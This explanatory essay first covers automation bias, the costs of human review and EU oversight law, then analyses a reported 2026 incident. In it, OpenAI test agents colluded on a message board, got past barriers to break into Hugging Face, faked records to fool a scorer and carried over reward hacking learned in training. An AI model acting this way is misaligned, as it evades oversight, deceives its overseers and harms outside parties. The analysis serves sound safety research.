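Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

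According to Skitka's final report to NASA, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

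The students made both mistakes that the term automation bias covers, failing to check the aid even though they thought it missed more events than it did. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes may therefore do little to change how they use it.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth using if all events matter equally, but not if the 12 include an emergency such as an engine fire.

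Aviation Today (2000) describes a test in which pilots flying a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not have justified doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there, so a reviewer may sincerely report a check she never made.

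### Radiologists and other professionals

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
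|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced doctors did much better, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap could come from differences between the images, because the table compares images with right and wrong suggestions rather than doctors with and without advice. The 30% error rate is also higher than a hospital would accept, although doctors who rarely saw a mistake might be even less alert to one.

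In a 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases alone, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

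When the tool wrongly flagged healthy patients, the readers correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% when they worked without it. A false alarm directs a doctor to something she can examine and dismiss, but when the tool misses a cancer, she has no reason to look again. The study was a small pilot, but the pattern is worrying because missing a cancer is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

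Other studies of professionals have found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they change their estimate to fall on the AI's side of a clinically important threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, while 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

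People can also be too suspicious of machine advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check the advice. All four that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks.

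This is a good reason not to apply the students' 65% to every profession. But Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing their own job, so expertise alone can't be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An office can address this by making outputs as easy to reject as to approve.

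Reviewers may also notice an error and still not stop it. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* describes a 2016 case in which a pharmacist picked the wrong drug from a computer list because its name was similar to that of the right one. A nurse noticed the discrepancy but assumed the electronic record was correct and gave the patient the wrong drug.

### When the person makes the machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the review expressed the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g.

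People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to use the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

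| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't judge well which of the AI's answers to reject, so she rejects some of the right ones.

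If that is correct, human review will become less useful for routine accuracy as AI systems improve, because the reviewer will more often be less accurate than the system. However, results varied widely between the experiments, and most of the systems were less capable than today's. In most of the experiments, people chose an answer with the AI's help, which is a different job from vetoing dangerous answers. Human-AI combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, than on decisions, though their gain over the better of the two working alone may have been due to chance.

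### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 1% of a program's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also overturns 1% of the right ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and she corrects 50 of them. She also overturns 99 of the 9,900 correct outputs, which brings the total to 149 errors and raises the error rate from 1% to 1.49%.

If e is the program's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs she overturns, then:

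error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. This reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about one correct output in 200, and that limit becomes stricter as the program improves.

An error count treats all errors as equal, though they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are payments to suppliers. Of the 100 wrong payments, 95 are £100 too high, and the other five are £50,000 too high because of a misplaced decimal point. Without review, the company loses £259,500. The reviewer catches four of the large errors, which are easy to spot, and 46 of the small ones, saving £204,600. If each of the 99 payments she wrongly stops costs £50 to sort out, her mistakes cost £4,950. Her review therefore saves the company about £200,000, even though it increases the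 number of errors.

If she had caught 50 small errors and none of the large ones, she would have saved £5,000 but caused trouble worth about the same amount. So it matters a lot which errors people catch. A reviewer is most valuable when the dangerous errors are easy to spot, such as a payment a hundred times too large. In the Nottingham study, by contrast, readers caught fewer of the cancers the AI had missed than they would have without its help.

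### How many reviewers it would take

If a program takes 10,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, an hour's actions take about 83 hours to check, so the program needs 84 reviewers working at once without a pause. To cover every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours, an organisation would have to employ about 350. If each check takes five minutes, which is still quick for a benefit claim, the program needs 834 reviewers at a time.

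If an organisation's 60 reviewers spend the full 30 seconds on each action, the queue grows by 2,800 actions an hour. If they cut each check to about 21 seconds, they keep up, and the records still list a human reviewer for every action. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts also have tight schedules and many cases.

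### Code that AI writes and people approve

Programmers at software companies submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

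The company approached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company closed the gap mainly by also using AI to review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Models that check other models' work may share their blind spots. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

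If these percentages start from about the same date as the growth in volume, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that people commented on rose despite the falling percentage because there were so many more pull requests.

He and colleagues looked for signs of damage and found few. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and people who think many outputs never needed human review can fairly cite it. It is weaker evidence about security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain, because neither would necessarily lead programmers to undo a change within a few weeks.

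AI-written pull requests at this company were about as likely to get a human reviewer as other pull requests by the same person in the same month. They also took about 20% longer from first review to completion, so people weren't simply approving them without checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar finding from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. The biggest change at the company was the quantity of code, which reviewers could not keep up with.

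The pattern is less consistent in open-source software, which anyone can read and many volunteers help write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

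*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. These contributions got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core project members, though caution would call for roughly the opposite.

Reviewers also have to stay good enough at the work to judge it. He et al. cite research suggesting that mostly experienced programmers can evaluate and debug AI-written code, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode these skills. They did not measure whether skills eroded at the company. Aviation Today similarly suggested that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to practise are probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time. If people learn to judge code by writing it, a company where AI writes 90% of the code may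 struggle to train new reviewers.

### Whether required oversight can make things worse

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. He thinks the requirement can do harm by creating a false sense of security and making it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

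Requiring human review can help a city justify buying software and give it someone to blame when the software is wrong. For example, a city might want to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children. Critics object that it is often wrong, but the city replies that a social worker will make every final decision, and buys it. When a family later suffers because of a bad prediction, the vendor says its software only gave advice, and the city blames the social worker for following it, even though she had forty cases that day and no way to see how the software had reached its score.

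Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in hospitals. A company may sell its product as "decision support" while busy doctors use it as a substitute for deciding, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. In one of their examples, software recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy even though he can't walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse who has talked to him would know about the stairs, but she can prevent the mistake only if she has the time to talk to him and the power to object.

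Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and get democratic approval. These requirements would have been a better defence against Robodebt than checks on each debt.

The natural reply to Green is that oversight can work if it is well designed, even though badly designed oversight fails. People did improve on the AI at identifying birds. Saadeh and colleagues, despite their worries, cite an analysis of over 100 trials in which computerised decision support improved both the care patients received and their health. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency would pass his test if it could show that its reviewers caught errors.

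It is hard to know which designs help. Dratsch suggested showing doctors how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Axios reports that doctors at Stanford made fewer mistakes when they saw an estimate of the AI's accuracy. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In Mosier and colleagues' experiment, pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

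Another design withholds the AI's advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, and wrong AI advice reduced this to 50%. Withholding the low-confidence advice raised it to 55%, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Anyone who adopts such a design should therefore measure the errors that matter most as well as overall accuracy.

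### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

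This is more realistic than a rule that only requires a person to be present. But the students in the flight simulator knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so an organisation shouldn't expect much from merely warning its staff about automation bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, it is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system in the first group that is already on the market by its date has to comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards,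 though separate terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems before the deadline and then change them as little as possible.

### Alternatives to reviewing everything

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which code may skip human review, and keep track of what people no longer examine. The same approach would work for other output. An organisation can require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. If 1% of the 10,000 hourly actions fit that description, nine reviewers can spend five minutes on each, which is far better than having 84 people spend 30 seconds on every action.

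The threshold for alerting a human reviewer has to be high enough that people take the alerts seriously. In 2010 a pipeline spilled nearly a million gallons of oil into Michigan wetlands after its operators repeatedly ignored critical alarms. Axios reports that earlier false alarms had led them to do so. A threshold for single actions also won't stop a faulty program that makes a thousand payments just below it.

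A cap on the total would stop that program. If software may pay out no more than £50,000 an hour, it can't lose more than £400,000 in an eight-hour day, even if nobody has noticed the fault. A cap on the number of actions limits harms that aren't financial, such as wrongly closing people's accounts. But a cap will also stop the program on legitimately busy days, so someone has to be available to decide whether to raise it.

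Reviewers can check a random sample of the remaining actions. Suppose a new fault affects 1% of them. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a reviewer who recognises half of all errors has about a 78% chance of spotting one. At five minutes each, checking the sample takes 25 hours, compared with 83 hours for a hasty look at all 10,000. People whose cases weren't in the sample still suffer the error, but the organisation learns about it much sooner. Sampling offers little protection against a rare disaster. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time.

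A delay before a decision takes effect can help if someone uses the time to check it. For example, a bank could hold a large transfer to a new account for a day and message the customer, who knows most about the payment and could object. Michigan's system also gave people time to reply, but this didn't help those who never saw its letters.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike lacked, limits how many people a new fault can reach, and an undo function limits how long the harm lasts. For example, when a coding agent asks to delete files, software can move them to a bin for 30 days, so a person can check after the action instead of before it. This works well for files but badly for anything people act on in the meantime, such as a letter telling someone she owes £9,000.

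### When review is worth its cost

A person should review an output when the harm she can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of her time, the delay and her own mistakes. Using the earlier symbols:

e × c × H > k + d + (1 − e) × f × h

H is the average harm from the errors the reviewer catches, k is the cost of checking one output, d is the harm from delaying it, and h is the harm when the reviewer overturns a correct output.

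In the supplier example, suppose delay costs nothing and a reviewer earns £30 an hour. Checking all 10,000 payments for 30 seconds each costs about £2,500, and her wrong reversals cost £4,950. Full review therefore costs about £7,450 and prevents £204,600 of losses, so it is clearly better than no review.

The company could do better still by reviewing only the large payments. Suppose only 200 of the payments are above £10,000, and they include the five large errors. Checking each for five minutes costs £500, and wrong reversals add about £100. If the reviewer again catches four of the five errors, the company spends about £600 to prevent £200,000 of losses. Reviewing the other 9,800 payments for 30 seconds each would cost about £7,300 more, including wrong reversals, and prevent only another £4,600 of losses, so the company should let them through and rely on caps and samples.

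The rule treats c as fixed, but c falls when reviewers are overloaded. Adding cases to a reviewer's pile can therefore make her less likely to catch errors in the cases she already had. An organisation can estimate c and f by slipping known errors into the pile, as the experimenters did, and should repeat the test whenever the workload or the software changes.

The answer also depends on whose harm the organisation counts. A company that overpays its suppliers loses its own money, but a government that wrongly collects debts gains money at the claimants' expense. If the government leaves the claimants' losses out of H, the formula will favour skipping the review.

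Proponents of the Kind view would object that c could be close to zero for the outputs that matter most if a capable system hid what those outputs did. More reviewers wouldn't help much then. A cap would still limit even unnoticed damage, as long as the system couldn't change the cap.

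## Whether recent AI agents erred or pursued goals

A limit on an AI system protects people only while the system can't get around it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Someone who holds the Degree view can see this as a badly designed test in which agents acted at machine speed with nobody checking them, while someone who holds the Kind view can see systems that pursued an objective past the limits their makers had set.

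Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. It often says that agents "believed" or "knew" something. This is shorthand for what the agents wrote as they worked, and it doesn't settle whether they had goals in any deeper sense.

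### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and under the instructions only the specified flaw counted.

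Many of the tasks were probably unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of them, exploiting the specified vulnerability can't produce the flag, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents on a server that supplied their software. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use with more safeguards.

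The agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task within a few hours. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI wasn't running such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

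OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were trying to find solutions online. Fortune (2026) also reported early on that they were looking for answers. When Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system sorted the agents into these groups, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test without doing it as instructed.

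On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They eventually ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

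OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the software server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

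The break-in was unusually large, but other agents have also misbehaved. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading AI companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. Wijk and colleagues write that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

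### The case for ordinary error

Familiar causes explain much of what happened in July. OpenAI gave persistent agents tasks they couldn't complete, connected them to a shared server with security flaws, and let them run for days without anyone approving their actions. Its staff saw warnings but didn't understand them, as happened at Knight Capital.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. If OpenAI had removed these impossible tasks, far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for another way to pass.

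Precautions that OpenAI already used elsewhere might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. When OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software setup from its products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold.

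The agents also made many mistakes. Some crashed their own runs while experimenting, and others set off false alarms and apologised to the group. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. The attack was based on a false belief about the scorer, and the agents seem to have found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer.

This explanation does not easily account for what the agents wrote about the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent noted that hacking outside systems was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Knight's trading software kept buying shares because nothing in it checked whether the order was complete, whereas these agents stated the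 relevant rule correctly and still broke it.

They also tried to falsify evidence. Agents had faked commands or results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators studied. These fakes were all small trials of a method the agents were developing to deceive the scorer. Another agent tried to change Hugging Face's code and described its malicious change as a temporary network check. Careless setup gave the agents the opportunity to do these things, but it doesn't explain why they did them.

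### The case for goals

The agents kept the same aim when they had to change methods. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, some tried to alter their records, and others tried to interfere with the scoring. Of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample, 66 also showed a broader interest in getting passwords or control of shared computers, which OpenAI had not asked them to get. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, since more access is useful for many goals.

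Some of the agents had aims wider than their assigned tasks. Near the end of their runs, several left small programs that would send information about the scorer to the others, and wrote that they would gain nothing from this themselves. Other agents volunteered for risky experiments, knowing that a failed experiment would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. One was asked to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree.

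These sacrifices look like evidence that the agents were not trying to preserve themselves, but not that they lacked goals. Bostrom had pointed out that a program with many copies may not need to protect any one of them. A less dramatic explanation is that the agents cooperated out of habit. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official communication tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to the improvised message board.

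Other details count against the idea that the agents were trying to escape human control. OpenAI agrees with Wijk and colleagues that the agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but made very little effort to hide from people. A system trying to escape control would have had good reason to hide from the people who could switch it off.

Some agents also raised ethical concerns. One considered the attack malicious, so it refused to join. Another asked the group whether it should email a real researcher to request access to private data, and dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be manipulating someone outside the test. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

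A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is good evidence that the agents weren't trying to cause damage, but weaker evidence that they had no goal, because an agent can pursue even an improper goal while taking care not to break anything.

The evidence about concealment also has weaknesses. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential material from their report, though they say the report discloses any removals important to their conclusions.

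The Threshold view explains the spread of the attack better than either of the others. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one of them found a way to read Hugging Face's private files and another shared it, the figure soon passed 90%. In the chain-of-errors model, each wrong action was triggering more than one further wrong action. Material the agents had left behind also remained after they were stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of it and used it to regain control of the software server. Their activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the earlier attack.

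### What the agents had learned in training

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. If the agents had broken the rules at random, training should not have made them steadily more likely to do so.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by sending it inputs and watching the outputs. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the website had no way to do this. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly. OpenAI's automated grading rewarded both agents, so the training made similar behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend.

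OpenAI found that attempts to probe computer systems outside the task also rose during one of these training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents weren't supposed to have, increased sharply.

This is some of the best evidence that the agents had a learned tendency to break rules when a task got hard. It fits Christiano's argument that current training produces models that seek high scores. But people who hold the Degree view can fairly say that OpenAI made an ordinary mistake, since it rewarded the wrong behaviour and got more of it. The two views agree on this history but disagree about whether developers can find and correct such rewards before models become capable enough to do serious harm.

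### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Researchers have also tried to measure whether AI failures look more like accidents or like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose two programs estimate a bill that is really £100. The first always gives £110, and the second gives £90 half the time and £110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first program's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance because its answers average £100.

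Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the program that always outputs £110 and 1 for the other program. They reason that a system pursuing a wrong goal would fail consistently, so bias would account for most of its error, while a "hot mess" would fail differently each time.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Harder questions might simply take longer and produce more scattered answers, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about equally accurate.

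Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

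The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would support the Degree view. It would also make some failures easier to reduce, because averaging ten independent answers cuts variance to a tenth. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because an error common to the answers remains in the average. It also doesn't help much with actions such as deleting a file, because an agent usually can't repeat them and average the results.

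### Objections to the measure

The main difficulty is that a model can become "more incoherent" even as its bias and variance both fall. Suppose a new version cuts bias² from 50 to 1 and variance from 50 to 9. Its total error falls from 100 to 10, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 90%.

The blogger RobertM makes a similar point in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. If a model has a tiny variance and an even tinier bias, nearly all its error counts as incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals people dislike. By the same measure, a rock would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also objects that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive people on purpose. A model that hid its aims by answering test questions correctly would produce no errors to measure.

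*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion even if one accepts the measure. Hägele and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's blog stated the conclusion more strongly than the paper did, and with fewer qualifications. A commenter on RobertM's post who appears to be one of them agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence, and said they would like to revise the blog post.

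Varied behaviour can also serve a steady aim. The agents at OpenAI tried many different methods to pass the same test, so a measure of their actions would show much more variance than a measure of what they were trying to achieve. One reply to Sohl-Dickstein's *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the essay the paper grew out of, suggests judging a system by how much it influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. By that standard, the agents' blunders are not very reassuring, because the agents still got into 41 servers.

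The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents one counts. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 3.5% of them joined, which makes the attack look like a rare malfunction. But that total includes many agents that had solvable tasks or never found the board, so the 533 better show what these agents did when they had both a motive and an opportunity.

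Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded the right things, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong things, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so the study's results are least reassuring about cases like the break-in.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as the simulated organisms did when they stopped replicating while Ofria's program was measuring them. The agents at OpenAI recognised their test and had read the paper describing it. They planned much of their work around how they thought the scorer would judge them.

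This makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A model in a hacking test might assume that hacking is welcome, and behave better when doing office work. But the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the test, so they can't have been very confused about this. A model might also behave better when it thinks someone is grading its conduct, so tests could make it look safer than it is.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement is encouraging, but it came from another version of the same test. It shows that instructions and setup can change what agents do in that test, but it is weaker evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. The remaining risk also depends on how many agents are running. If 3% of agents would attack an outside system under the test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 300 in every million that would do so.

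### What would tell the two apart

One experiment would be to run the agents again with only solvable tasks. If they stopped breaking rules, and still behaved well when an unrelated task became difficult, this would favour the Degree view's explanation. If they kept cheating on tasks they could solve honestly, it would favour the Kind view's explanation.

Another would be to let agents report that a task is impossible, but give no marks for the report. An agent that still reported the problem honestly would be putting the instructions ahead of its score. If OpenAI gave full marks for a correct report, the result would reveal little, because an agent that wanted only a high score would make the report too.

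Researchers could also run the same agent a hundred times on one impossible task and sort the runs by what the agent was trying to achieve, rather than by which actions it took. If it gave up in some runs, went in circles in others and cheated in only a few, it would look like a hot mess. If it tried to cheat in nearly every run and switched methods whenever one failed, the cheating would be hard to call an accident.

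The strongest evidence for the Kind view would be agents that broke rules only when they thought people weren't watching, or that kept pursuing the same unwanted aim in unrelated tasks. An ordinary fault shouldn't depend on whether an agent thinks it is being watched. Researchers could test for the first kind of evidence by telling some agents that a person will check their work and leading others to think that nobody will. Both situations would have to be convincing, which will get harder as models become better at recognising tests.

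Nobody outside OpenAI can run these experiments on the model that led the attack. OpenAI has encrypted it and says its own researchers can't use it either. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had also agreed with OpenAI on a list of questions that left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

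## Whether catastrophic AI risk can be put into numbers

An insurer who thinks the Hugging Face break-in was an ordinary software failure can estimate the chance of another from past failures, adjusting for the speed and number of today's agents. If the agents were early examples of systems that work against their makers, the insurer has much less relevant evidence, because the past failures of trading programs and benefit software never involved attempts to get around their limits. The dispute over whether AI risk is new is therefore partly about which past failures count as evidence.

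There is no record of the worst AI outcomes from which to estimate their probability. Nuclear engineers have a milder version of this problem, since they need to know how likely a meltdown is in a new reactor that has never had one.

### Fault trees and event trees

One way to estimate the risk of a disaster nobody has seen is to break it into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1975 American study of reactor safety with the first large-scale use of two tools for doing this, fault trees and event trees.

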